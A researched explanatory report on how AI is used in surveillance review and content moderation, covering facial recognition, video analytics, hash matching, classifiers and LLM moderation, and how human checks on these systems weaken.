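# AI in surveillance review and content moderation, and what becomes of the human check

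## What is being automated, and what counts as a human check

Surveillance review and content moderation both involve searching a large body of material for the small part that someone may want to act on, such as a wanted person in a crowd, an abuse image in a private message, or a post that breaks a platform's rules. People once did nearly all of this searching, but software now does much of it. A person may approve what the software finds, supervise it from a distance, or hear of a case only when somebody complains. Judging such a system requires knowing how often the software is wrong and what the people involved can still do about its mistakes.

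### How people did the work

In British CCTV control rooms of the 2000s, one operator could be responsible for hundreds of cameras, and police often went through the recordings afterwards. After the London riots of August 2011, they had more than 200,000 hours of footage, most of it dark and of poor quality. *CCTV and the super-recognisers* (Davis, 2021) reports that people identified about 4,000 rioters from the images, while a face recognition system identified one. That software is long out of date, so the comparison reveals little about machines today. Davis's evidence about people is less dated. In an experiment at London's Science Museum, 44% of visitors failed to match a good-quality CCTV video to the actor standing next to the screen, and 33% got it wrong when the video showed somebody else. Other researchers found that experienced passport officers did no better as a group than novices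 at comparing faces.

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, are an extreme example of people checking private messages. Officers in postal uniforms worked inside the sorting offices and compared passing letters with boards of names and addresses. Couriers took the selected letters to Stasi buildings, where staff steamed them open, copied them and usually resealed them, normally within twelve hours. According to Stasi-Mediathek, an online archive of the service's records, 2,192 officers worked in mail control in October 1989. Their wages alone limited how much the state could read. Much of today's message scanning has the narrower aim of finding child sexual abuse material (CSAM), but it follows the same routine of a quick comparison against a list and then a slower look at the contents.

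YouTube's early reviewers did the same work on public posts. In 2006, videos that users reported went into a queue, and YouTube (2006) promised that an employee would look at each one before any removal, while admitting that its small team made mistakes. Type Investigations (2016) describes a human check that could last seconds. Reviewers watched a couple of seconds of each video, then clicked one of four buttons: approve, mark as adults-only, remove, or remove with a penalty to the account.

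The volume of content then grew beyond what the staff could handle. Barrett (2020), in *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, counted 15,000 moderators for Facebook and Instagram, and more than three million items a day that users or software reported on Facebook alone. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had conceded in 2018 that moderators got more than one case in ten wrong. Barrett calculated that they would make 300,000 mistakes a day if they reviewed all three million items. Human review is therefore a poor standard for measuring the software's accuracy.

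### How automation spread

Automated moderation began with spam filters, keyword lists and the matching of known files. In December 2009 Microsoft gave PhotoDNA to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), whose staff were then reviewing 250,000 images and videos a week (Microsoft, 2009). PhotoDNA reduces a photograph to a compact fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images, a technique called hash matching. The Next Web's *Facebook combats child pornography with Microsoft’s PhotoDNA* (2011) reports that Facebook became the first online service to join Microsoft in using it, in May 2011. Hash matching finds copies of files that somebody has already judged. To judge new material, platforms adopted classifiers, which are trained models that score whether an item belongs to a category such as extremist content. In 2017 Facebook described its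 own use of them as "fairly recent". When the pandemic sent moderators home in March 2020, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter worried about leaks if people reviewed posts there, and relied on software instead. The digital-rights group EFF asked at the time that this be temporary and now describes it as a permanent feature of online speech. The newest stage uses large language models (LLMs), general text models that can apply a written policy to a post. *Algorithmic gatekeepers*, by the European civil-liberties organisation ECNL, lists removal, behaviour detection and notices to users among their tasks. *Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026) finds a gap between platforms' written rules and the way AI enforces them.

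There are good reasons for the shift besides cost. EFF, which criticizes much of it, says the main benefit is that software can spare moderators some of the horrific material that damages their mental health. The R Street Institute, a US think tank, points out that nobody reviews most police body-camera footage. An audit in Spokane, Washington, found that blurring a person or object took 11 minutes of staff time for each minute of video. Without software, police footage would often go unreviewed.

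### From capture to inspection

Cameras, messages and posts pass through much the same chain.

| Step | Cameras | Private messages | Public posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capture | A camera films passers-by | A user sends a message or file | A user publishes a post |
| Detection | Software finds faces and compares them with a watchlist | Software compares files with known ones, or a classifier examines new material | Software examines the post, or another user reports it |
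| Score and threshold | The match is close enough to raise an alert | The file matches, or its score is high enough | The score for a rule violation is high enough |
| Human review | An officer compares the two faces | A reviewer opens the file | A moderator applies the platform's rules |
| Action | A stop or an arrest | A closed account, a report to NCMEC | Removal, lower ranking, a penalty |
| Appeal | A complaint or a court case | An appeal to the company | An appeal to the platform |
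| Outside inspection | A court or regulator | A court or regulator | A regulator or independent auditor |

An alert (or flag) is the system's signal that an item may match what somebody set it to look for. The threshold is the score above which the system raises an alert. Human review means that a person examines the alert and can reject it, either before or after the action. Some systems have no human review. In Barrett's chart of Facebook's process in 2020, an alert or user report goes to a moderator, the moderator removes the item or leaves it up, and the process ends with a possible appeal. Outside inspection has to come from somebody the platform does not control.

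### How often an alert is right

A false positive is an alert about an innocent person or item, and a false negative is a true case that the system misses. Which error matters more depends on the use. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) contrasts a bank that blocks a legitimate payment with a clinic that misses a breast cancer.

Four rates describe the errors:

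- The base rate is how common true cases are among everything scanned.
- The hit rate is the share of true cases that trigger an alert.
- The false positive rate is the share of innocent people or items that trigger one.
- Precision is the share of alerts that are correct.

People often confuse the last two. The false positive rate starts from all the innocent people who walk past, and precision starts from the alerts that land on a reviewer's screen. The other three rates determine precision:

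precision = (base rate × hit rate) ÷ [(base rate × hit rate) + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate]

The numerator is the share of people scanned who are true cases and trigger an alert. The denominator is that share plus the share who are innocent and trigger an alert.

Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera, 20 of them are on the watchlist, and the hit rate is 90%. The system picks out 18 of the 20. With a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the other 99,980 people produce about 100 false alerts. Only 18 of the roughly 118 alerts are correct, a precision of 15%. The table adds two variations.

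| On the watchlist, per 100,000 passers-by | False positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 1 in 1,000 | 18 | about 100 | 15% |
| 20 | 1 in 100,000 | 18 | about 1 | 95% |
| 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,800 | 98 | 95% |

A vendor could accurately say that the system in the top row clears 99.9% of innocent people, even though 85 of every 100 alerts flag the wrong person. A better hit rate would barely help, since catching all 20 wanted people would raise precision only from 15% to 17%. Precision improves more with a lower false positive rate or, as the bottom row shows, in a crowd where wanted people are a hundred times as common. Because precision depends on where a system is used, a figure from one deployment may not carry over to the next.

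The table also uses a 90% hit rate in every row, which is generous. An operator can cut false alerts by raising the threshold, but doing so will generally miss some true cases too. Getting from the top row to the middle one without missing more true cases requires better software or better images.

### What the person is there to do

At 15% precision, about 100 of the 118 alerts are false, so the reviewer's job is mostly to reject alerts. Whether the reviewer can stop them in time depends on the role.

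A human *in the loop* must approve each action. Under the definition on the Spanish government's open-data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), the AI makes a suggestion and a person validates or corrects it before anything happens. An officer who compares two faces before stopping anyone has this role. A human *on the loop* supervises a system that acts by itself and intervenes only when necessary (*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, 2025). A moderation manager who watches removal figures and can switch off a misfiring classifier has this second role. In a third arrangement, a person looks at a case only after a complaint, so no human is involved when the system acts, and an innocent user who doesn't complain never gets a review.

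One company can use several of these arrangements at once. YouTube says in its enforcement FAQ that its technology removes spam and new uploads of videos it has already reviewed and found in violation, while a reviewer assesses other material that its automated systems flag. A re-uploaded video has had a human check of a sort, but on an earlier copy, and if the original decision was wrong, the software repeats the mistake with each upload. Because the answer varies within such a platform, it is better to ask whether a human reviews removals for each type of violation separately.

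A person assigned to oversee a system may not be able to do so effectively. The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research: the person needs a means of overriding the system, enough information to evaluate its decision, real freedom to disagree with it, and intentions that fit the role. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn of an illusion of control where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to prevent it. They also argue that checking single outputs is only one layer of oversight. Someone also has to look at combined results over days or weeks, because a reviewer who handles one alert at a time may never notice that false alerts fall mainly on one group.

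### Four ways a check erodes

A human check can weaken while its official description stays the same. The organisation may remove the reviewer, the reviewer may come to approve almost everything, software may choose what the reviewer sees, or the outside inspector may lose powers or staff.

YouTube's second quarter of 2020 is a well-documented case of removing human reviewers. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) acknowledges that, with most reviewers at home, the company took down more videos than in any previous quarter. It says the company had to choose between enforcing too little and enforcing too much, and chose too much. According to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000, and YouTube reinstated 161,000 videos, about four times as many as in the previous quarter. Reinstatements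 went from roughly a quarter of the number of appeals to about half. These figures leave out uploaders who did not appeal, so they probably understate the wrongful removals. Still, a jump in successful appeals is one of the few signs outsiders can observe that human review is missing.

A very high approval rate is harder to interpret. According to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. That could reflect a good tool or automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer and overlook evidence against it. Interpreting an approval rate requires knowing the system's precision, the share of its alerts that are correct. A careful reviewer will approve about 95% of alerts if 95% are correct, but a reviewer who approves 95% when only 15% are correct has stopped checking.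 The evidence is clearer in Robodebt, the Australian scheme that matched tax and welfare records between 2016 and 2019 and issued debt notices. Investigations found that many employees processed the notices without proper review, under management targets that rewarded volume over accuracy. The employees had the authority to override the system, but the targets discouraged them from using it.

Even a diligent reviewer can check only what is in the queue. If software fills the queue, the reviewer can catch false positives but not false negatives, because a missed case produces no alert, no review and usually no appeal. Zuckerberg told US senators in 2018 that, of the ISIS and Al Qaeda content Facebook removed, AI had flagged 99% before any human saw it. This much-quoted figure doesn't measure how much the company missed. Queues also had gaps before automation. YouTube said in 2006 that many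 prohibited videos stayed up simply because nobody had reported them. The remedy is to have people examine a random sample of the material that raised no alert. The EDPS cautions that sampling happens after the fact, when harm may already have occurred, and doesn't help people whose cases fall outside the sample.

Failures of outside inspection are harder to notice, because the system keeps working as before. When England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help with a review but was asked to sign non-disclosure agreements. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. An inspector stripped of its powers would be in the same position. An inspector can also have powers but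 not know what there is to inspect. In New Orleans, police used live facial recognition in the French Quarter outside the legal limits and without telling elected officials, and the operation became public only through reporting by *The Washington Post*.

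## How cameras turn footage into alerts

The New Orleans cameras were used to find faces, but software can also detect number plates, objects such as guns and bags, and patterns of behaviour. Newer software lets operators find a scene by typing a description of it. These techniques differ in what someone must specify beforehand and in how much of the result a person sees.

### Facial recognition

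Live and retrospective facial recognition follow the same steps:

1. Software finds each face in the picture and crops it out.
2. A trained model converts the face into a template, a list of numbers that often has several hundred entries. Training pushes photographs of the same person towards similar lists and photographs of different people towards dissimilar ones.
3. The software compares the new template with every stored one and gives each pair a similarity score.
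4. It discards scores below the threshold, if there is one.
5. It raises an alert or returns a list of candidates.

A common measure of similarity treats two templates, a and b, as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Identical templates score 1, but a score is not the probability that two pictures show the same person. Vendors may also use their own scales. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025), a test of software for British police, the best thresholds were between 3052 and 3981.

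In live use, the stored templates come from a watchlist. Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) describes police cameras scanning tourists, shoppers and office workers in a busy London street on a weekday in May 2026. If a person scores below the threshold, no officer looks at the comparison, and the Metropolitan Police says it deletes the biometric data, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. When a score is high enough, an officer compares the two faces and decides whether to stop the person. The force says the technology has helped it arrest about 2,500 wanted people since the start of 2024.

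A retrospective search starts from a still image of an unknown person, such as a frame from CCTV, and usually returns a ranked list of the most similar faces in a database. The National Physical Laboratory assumed lists of up to 200 candidates for these searches, and up to six when an officer photographs somebody with a mobile device and searches on the spot. The software selects and ranks the candidates, and officers decide whether any of them is the right person.

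A face search can return candidates even when the right person is not in the database. Its two settings are the number of matches to return and the threshold, which is the minimum similarity score for a match. With the threshold at zero, the software returns the most similar faces in the database, however poor the resemblance. Only a search with a threshold can return no matches. The US standards agency NIST (2019) calls a search without a threshold "investigation" and a search with one "identification". In the British test, the software ran without a threshold and ranked the right face first in all 3,513 searches for people who were in the database. With that setting, it would also have returned faces for people who were not in it.

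A threshold reduces this problem, but a larger database offers more chances of finding a lookalike. Suppose that a stranger has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, and that the comparisons are independent. The chance that a search of N strangers returns at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N

A threshold that works for a small watchlist may be useless for a large database. If one in a million comparisons produces a false match, a search of a 1,000-face watchlist has a 0.1% chance of returning at least one stranger. For 180,000 images, roughly the size of the British test database, the chance is about 16%. Clearview AI, whose service more than 3,000 US agencies use, has a database of 70 billion images, according to the R Street Institute. At the same threshold, a search there would return about 70,000 strangers.

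The reviewer can't always rely on the score either. NIST found that in at least 5% of images, the right person often ranked first but with a score too weak to distinguish true matches from false ones, so a human had to judge. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology* describes FBI search results as investigative leads, not positive identifications. Some US police have still treated a lead as proof, and wrongful arrests have followed.

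An outside organisation that runs the search can also bypass the official reviewer. A 2022 New Orleans ordinance, written on the assumption that police would run the searches, required trained examiners at a state facility to oversee them. But *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move* (Lartey, 2025) reports that the live alerts came from 200 cameras on private property that fed video to a nonprofit, Project NOLA.

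### Objects, people and number plates

Developers train an object detection model on many labelled pictures of, say, suitcases until it can draw a box around a suitcase in new footage and attach a confidence score. Tracking software then links the boxes from frame to frame by position and appearance, combining hundreds of detections into one person's path across a station.

Software can find the same person on another camera without using the face. The official evaluation of France's camera experiment, on the government information site Vie publique, describes a European research programme called Prevent that used clothing colour and general build to look for the owners of abandoned bags. Two French transport operators, SNCF and RATP, cancelled their 2024 trials of it, partly because French law did not provide for such searches. A ban on facial recognition alone may therefore leave other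 ways to follow someone.

Number-plate readers find the plate, convert it into text and compare the text with a list of wanted vehicles. An officer who receives an alert can check the plate by eye, which matters because one misread character may flag the wrong car. Readers may also store records of vehicles that are on no list, and these records can go unseen until somebody searches them. Flock Safety, a US company, records the plates and other characteristics of every vehicle that passes its cameras, and thousands of agencies in 49 states can search and share the data, according to Fortune (2026).

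The search may work without a license plate. In *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) discusses a presentation in which a company offers police a way to locate several vehicles they believe are travelling together.

### Rules for behaviour

A behaviour alert combines detection with a rule. A suitcase is only an object, but a suitcase with nobody beside it for a minute can trigger an alert. France tested such rules under a law passed for the 2024 Olympics, and a decree listed the eight events that software could look for:

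- abandoned objects
- the presence or use of weapons
- a person or vehicle going against the usual direction of travel
- a person or vehicle entering a forbidden or sensitive zone
- a person on the ground after a fall
- crowd movements
- too great a density of people
- the start of a fire

The law prohibited facial recognition and any link to other personal data. By the end of 2024, police, the two transport operators and the city of Cannes had tried the software at about 30 events, using around 800 cameras.

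Each camera needed its own calibration. Technicians drew the zone for the software to monitor, chose the events to detect and set limits, such as more than ten people at a density above five per square metre. RATP set a minimum of 30 seconds between alerts of the same kind from the same zone. Drawing the zones was difficult because a camera image is flat. A passenger standing safely on a platform could seem to be on the track because their head and torso overlapped it in the picture. If somebody knocked the camera, the zone no longer matched the view.

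The operator then received the video and the name of the event, but nothing marked the part of the picture that had set off the alert. RATP would have liked such a marking, while SNCF preferred staff to examine the image without being steered. By law, an alert alone could not justify a decision about anyone. That safeguard depended on operators having time to look. At the Cannes film festival, the software raised 37,194 alerts and operators handled 25,639, leaving nearly a third unchecked. None of the alerts they handled required sending an officer.

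Many of the errors had visible causes. The software could not tell people apart, so a stranger standing near an abandoned bag could make it seem attended. If an owner's clothes were the colour of the floor, the software could miss the owner and treat the bag as abandoned. The software also mistook benches, puddles and seated homeless people for abandoned objects. In fall detection, it confused a kerb with a person, and in fire detection it reacted to car lights and illuminated signs.

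Only Cannes tested weapon detection. The system reacted to outstretched arms and people scratching their noses, and missed police guns held close to the body. It improved after the city used lower cameras and better settings, but even then, the only alert that sent officers to the scene was for a blunt katana won at a fairground stall. The R Street Institute notes that AI in the United States has mistaken a bag of crisps for a gun.

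An alert can also be correct under the system's rule but useless. During the Olympics, SNCF counted 102 correct alerts for abandoned objects, of which 81 were for cleaning equipment. An inspector who asks for a system's precision needs to know whether such alerts count as correct.

### Searching video in ordinary words

In all these systems, somebody chooses the targets before the software runs. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil-rights group, recalls that its 2019 report on video analytics described software that sent an alarm when certain conditions were met. Older tools offered a few dozen preset searches. The Financial Times reported in June 2026 that newer tools have largely removed this restriction, in an article also published by The Irish Times as *AI spying tools unnerve Putin as surveillance risks mount* (2026). An operator can now describe almost anything,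 such as one man passing a bag to another, a recently repainted vehicle, or a person who has changed clothes several times in a day.

A European official told the newspaper, "We are able to look for behaviour, not objects," and called this "the holy grail of surveillance". Schneier (2026) quotes the same passage in *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* and highlights the ability to get answers to natural-language questions about footage.

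The tools rely on vision-language models, which process both pictures and text. In one common design, developers train a model on pictures paired with captions until a picture and its description produce similar lists of numbers. A search then works much like a face search:

1. Software cuts the footage into frames or short clips, converts each into a list of numbers, and stores it with the camera and time.
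2. The operator types a description, and the model converts the words into a list of the same kind.
3. The software ranks the clips by their similarity to the description.
4. The operator watches the highest-ranked clips and decides whether any of them shows the scene.

To spot somebody who changes clothes, the system must also link sightings of the same person. Other products write a text description of a clip, which a reviewer can read without checking the footage. One of them, XProtect Video Summarization, can run on alerts, on a schedule or on request, according to SecurityBrief UK.

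Searching footage with AI saves a lot of time. A site with dozens of cameras can produce hundreds of hours of footage around a single incident, a product manager explains in *The Limits of AI in Video Forensic Search* (Wilson, 2026). Rotem Abeles, co-founder of the surveillance company Airis, told the Financial Times that work that once took days now takes minutes. Intelligence services already use such searches, and police can apply them to cameras they own. Local authorities in China are adding vision and language models to millions of old cameras, according to The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*.

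Plain-language search also lets the person at the keyboard, rather than lawmakers and managers, decide what to look for. In France, a decree fixed the eight events, and a national laboratory tested competing products before the state bought any. No laboratory can test every sentence an officer might type, and a good result for "red van" reveals little about how well a product will find "man acting nervously". The French evaluators expected the new models to perform very well but to be complex to regulate. The ranking problem also applies here, because a search for something that never happened will still bring up the closest-matching clips unless the product applies a cutoff.

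Flock announced a natural-language search tool in August 2025 that finds a few dozen relevant images in seconds, according to Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025). 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found at least hundreds of searches for people by US police, including one for a "person on skateboard". Some searches mentioned race or signs of political affiliation. Unlike a face watchlist, which requires somebody to name the wanted person, a search by description can bring up every passer-by who fits it.

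### Police body-camera footage

AI now helps police use body-camera footage that once sat unwatched. Companies such as Axon and Motorola Solutions sell tools that search recordings or analyse digital evidence, according to Stateline's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind*. Other tools assess officers' behaviour, which has made police unions wary of a "digital supervisor", the R Street Institute reports. Software can make it practical to search for misconduct across a whole archive that no supervisor could watch. But if the software also chooses which recordings a supervisor opens, supervisors still won't watch the rest.

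Software also drafts police reports from the recordings. After a search for an escaped suspect, an Oklahoma sergeant docked his camera and within seconds had a draft that he called completely accurate. The R Street Institute also mentions a case in which an AI draft turned an officer into a frog. An officer who was there can easily catch an error like that, but a missing sentence or a misheard word is harder to notice and may later matter in court. Experts interviewed by Stateline recommend that people verify all AI-written text and be able to trace it to the original audio and video.

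Body cameras can also raise live alerts. In late 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing cameras that use facial recognition to alert officers to people wanted for serious crimes. The officer checks the match during an encounter, when there may be little time to compare two faces.

### Settings an inspector should ask for

An inspector needs to know the current threshold, when and why it last changed, and who can change it. After a test revealed possible bias in the software that British forces use to search a national database, police chiefs ordered a higher threshold. Forces then complained of too few leads, according to Biometric Update's *London police facial recognition expansion casts wide net*. Alerts may also be rare only because the setting is strict. RATP set the speed threshold for a "crowd movement" so high that it received no such alerts during the Olympics.

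The watchlist rules should state who can add a face or plate, on what grounds, and for how long. London police create their list less than 24 hours before a live deployment and delete it immediately afterwards, according to Computer Weekly. The Home Office's *Live facial recognition standard operating procedures* (2025), updated in February 2026, set out requirements that an inspector can compare with local practice. For a retrospective search, the equivalent questions are which database the police use, how large it is, and how many candidates the search returns.

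Whether a vendor's accuracy figure applies depends on image quality. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) obtained its low error rates mostly from excellent mugshots taken with an attendant present, and warns of lower accuracy elsewhere. The faces in the British test had about 200 pixels between the eyes. An inspector should ask how poor an image the system accepts and whether anybody has tested it on images that bad. Distance, light and weather also limit behaviour rules. French operators calibrated their cameras in fine weather before the Olympics, and heavy rain then forced them to switch some off.

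Retention rules should cover footage, templates and alerts separately. The French experiment allowed collected data to be kept for up to twelve months. Deleting the templates of passers-by who trigger no alert protects them less if the video is kept, because somebody can create the templates again. Plain-language search makes old footage more revealing, since police can later search it for things that no software could find when it was recorded.

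The log should record who searched, the exact words or image they used, their reason, what the system returned, and what the reviewer decided. It should also include rejected alerts, because nobody can calculate precision without them. Flock says its permanent audit logs help identify improper access, but someone still has to read them. Stateline reports one case of misuse in which a former officer in Costa Mesa, California, pleaded guilty to using police databases and Flock cameras to monitor his wife, a mistress and several romantic rivals.

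A complete log of alerts still leaves out the events the software missed. At Vaires-sur-Marne, a Paralympic venue, the software detected two police patrols in a restricted zone, but nobody had checked whether it had missed others. The French evaluators asked the police to check, and those two patrols turned out to be the only ones there that day.

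## How messages and posts are scanned

Scanning of messages and posts has broadened much as video search has, from hash matching to classifiers and then to LLMs, and each broader method depends more on judgement.

### Matching known files

Hash matching can use two kinds of fingerprint. An exact hash, such as MD5, depends on every bit of a file, so changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash. It finds only identical copies but almost never makes a false match. A perceptual hash depends on what the picture looks like, so a resized copy gets a similar hash. Microsoft runs both MD5 and the perceptual hash PhotoDNA on files shared through its consumer services, according to its *How we use Technology to detect harmful content*.

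According to Microsoft, PhotoDNA turns an image grey, lays a grid over it and gives each tiny square a number. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, works through a simpler version in its *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022). It divides a picture into 25 squares and labels each one 1 or 0, depending on whether it is brighter or darker than average. To compare two pictures, software counts the bits that differ between their hashes. The first hash below is Ofcom's, and the other two are invented.

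| Picture | Hash | Bits that differ from the listed picture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Listed picture | 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011 | 0 |
| Edited copy | 01000 01011 01010 01101 11011 | 2 |
| Unrelated picture | 10110 01100 11010 00101 01110 | 12 |

With a cut-off of three bits, the edited copy matches and the unrelated picture does not. A looser cut-off would find copies that had been edited more heavily, but it would also match more innocent pictures that look similar.

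PDQ, which Facebook released in 2019, gives each picture a 256-bit hash, and its developers recommend a cut-off of 30 differing bits for a match. The hashes of unrelated pictures should differ in about 128 bits, since each bit has an even chance of differing. McKeown and Buchanan (2023), in *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques*, found an average of 128 in about 50 million comparisons between random photographs. The results varied so little that PDQ should rarely match two unrelated pictures by chance.

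Edited copies are harder to match. In *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019) tested PDQ on 225,887 abuse images from Australian police investigations. It matched 99.96% of them after a change of file format, but missed just over half after they added a large, opaque logo. Cropping away less than 5% of a picture or rotating it by more than about five degrees could also prevent a match. PDQ can store extra hashes for rotated and flipped versions, but finding cropped copies that way would have required a cut-off near 60 and produced more false matches.

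Hash matching cannot recognise a person or object, and it cannot find a new abuse image, even one whose subject closely resembles those of known images. In Ofcom's example, two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, but similar photographs of two different hamburgers might. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) reports that the hash-matching tools PhotoDNA and PDQ are both vulnerable to attacks that edit a listed image to hide it or build an innocent-looking image to match one. In 2022 Ofcom found little evidence of how well such attacks would work at scale outside the laboratory.

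Even when software accurately matches a post to an image in a bank of banned images, the removal is a mistake if the image should not be in the bank. In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of police officers beating someone. Sixteen months later, Meta's software removed it, along with other people's copies, because the company had wrongly added the cartoon to its bank. According to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, 215 users appealed and 98% won. Yet the cartoon stayed in the bank until the Board took up the case, so the software could keep removing new copies.

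The Board told Meta to recheck any entry whose removals are often overturned on appeal. Meta says in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* that it has begun testing a "hygiene sweep" that uses appeals to find such mistakes. Mistakes can also spread between companies. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) describes sharing hashes of terrorist propaganda so that other services can remove the same files.

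Lists of abuse images are harder for outsiders to check because possessing the originals may be illegal, so outsiders must rely largely on the organisation that compiles the list. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* states that NCMEC analysts review a file at least three times before adding its hash to the list for technology companies. By the end of 2025, NCMEC had shared more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 providers.

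### Classifiers for new images and grooming

A provider needs a classifier to find new abuse images. Normally, people label thousands of examples according to written guidelines, and training adjusts the model until its scores agree with the labels. The model is never given the guidelines themselves. Palla, Redondo García and other Spotify staff (2025) point out in *Policy-as-Prompt* that annotators disagree about some examples. When the guidelines change, relabelling the old examples is often impractical, so a model may keep enforcing a rule that the company has dropped.

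The law also makes it hard for developers to train abuse-image classifiers on illegal images. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* describes a workaround that combines classifiers trained separately and legally on related traits, starting with sexual activity and age. The system must estimate age from appearance, which is difficult with older teenagers and young-looking adults. Nudity alone is also poor evidence of abuse, since parents photograph children in the bath and may send a doctor a picture of a rash.

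Human review matters more when a classifier flags a picture than when a hash matches, because a hash match normally means somebody has already judged the picture, while a classifier may flag one that nobody has judged. A mistake can seriously harm the user, because many people rely on one account to get into many other services.

Providers have a growing legal reason to look for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online intending to sexually abuse them. In 2025, NCMEC received 1.4 million reports of online enticement, a broader category that includes sexual blackmail. That was 158% more than in 2024, partly because a new US law requires companies to report enticement.

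Grooming may not be evident from any single message. An adult might ask a child about school, compliment them and suggest moving to another app, and each message could be innocent. A classifier can score the whole conversation, but its only information about the users' ages may be what they entered when they signed up, and it has to infer intent from their words. Code words are also unreliable. "Cheese pizza" can stand for child pornography, but the phrase also spread through the PizzaGate conspiracy theory, and most people who type it presumably mean the food. A reviewer needs the surrounding conversation to tell the difference, so checking an alert properly means reading more private messages.

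### Giving the policy to an LLM

An LLM can work from the written policy without first learning it from labelled examples. Palla and colleagues call this "policy-as-prompt". In outline, it works like this:

1. Staff write the policy as instructions, perhaps with examples of posts that break it and posts that do not.
2. Software combines the instructions and a user's post in one prompt.
3. The model returns a decision and a reason.
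4. The platform acts on the decision or sends the case to a person.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that checks posts against rules a platform supplies. A gaming forum could give it a rule about posts that discuss cheating. Running such a model on every post is slow and expensive, so OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to select which posts its own internal version examines. Posts that the classifiers miss don't reach the model or a human reviewer.

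A platform also has to decide which cases count as uncertain. It might send a person the posts that the model labels borderline, or those on which two models disagree. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would use LLMs for a second opinion on some content (Bernard, 2025, *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*). On large platforms, people now mostly review edge cases and appeals and label training data, according to *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026). A model can be wrong without being uncertain, so this division of work can leave some errors unreviewed. The model's written reason for a decision helps a reviewer see how it applied the policy, but a fluent reason may also persuade the reviewer to accept a bad decision.

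The main advantage of using an LLM is speed. To change a trained classifier's policy, a company has to label new examples and retrain it. With an LLM, it can edit a sentence in the prompt, which is useful when a new scam or slur appears. Neumann and colleagues caution that staff still have to write and test the new prompt, which limits how fast a company can safely move. Speed also doesn't guarantee accuracy. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples could still outperform its model that works from a written policy.

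The other gain is language coverage. Meta (2026) says its newer AI systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier ones covered about 80 languages. That figure doesn't measure how well the systems work in each language. Neumann and colleagues list weaker performance outside English among the reasons that platforms had not widely let LLMs moderate on their own. EFF reported in July 2026 that automated moderation was faltering in Arabic and doing worse in languages with fewer resources.

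Platforms lose some repeatability when they scan posts with an LLM instead of hash matching. The same file, hash list and cut-off always produce the same result, but an LLM may judge the same post differently on another day. One cause is that most LLMs choose their words partly at random. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) found that small models rarely came close to full consistency when they answered the same multiple-choice questions repeatedly.

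Moderation models can be consistent. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) ran the same posts containing slurs through several models three times, and each model gave nearly identical reasons on every run. But a model can repeat the same mistake each time, so matching answers from one model are not independent evidence that it is right.

The wording of the prompt can matter too. Palla and colleagues warn that replacing paragraphs with bullet points, or changing the punctuation, can significantly alter the results. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) is somewhat reassuring, reporting that two models kept the same decision on 95% and 96% of randomly chosen posts as its policy prompts became more detailed. Some of the changed decisions were presumably improvements, since the added detail was meant to help. Still, at those rates, the level of detail in the policy would change the decisions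 on 40,000 to 50,000 of every million posts.

The model may also change. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked how chatbots and a moderation tool handled sensitive topics, and found changes over time that the companies had not documented. A user who appeals after such a change may get a different answer for reasons unrelated to the post. To reproduce a decision, an inspector needs the exact prompt, the model version and its settings. The platform may not have all of these, because the model's developer can add instructions that take priority over the platform's.

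### Encryption and scanning on the device

All these methods need readable content. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, and the company's server passes along data it cannot read. A hash of the encrypted data has no useful relation to a hash of the original picture, so the server cannot check the picture against its list.

One way around this is client-side scanning, which checks content on the user's device before encryption or after decryption. In 2021, Apple proposed using a perceptual hash called NeuralHash to detect known abuse images on users' devices. In SafeToNet Foundation's *Safeguarding Podcast* (2021), PhotoDNA's co-creator Hany Farid discussed the claim that this was the start of a slippery slope. In 2024, *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* still listed Apple among the few organisations it studied that did not proactively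 scan uploads with perceptual hashes.

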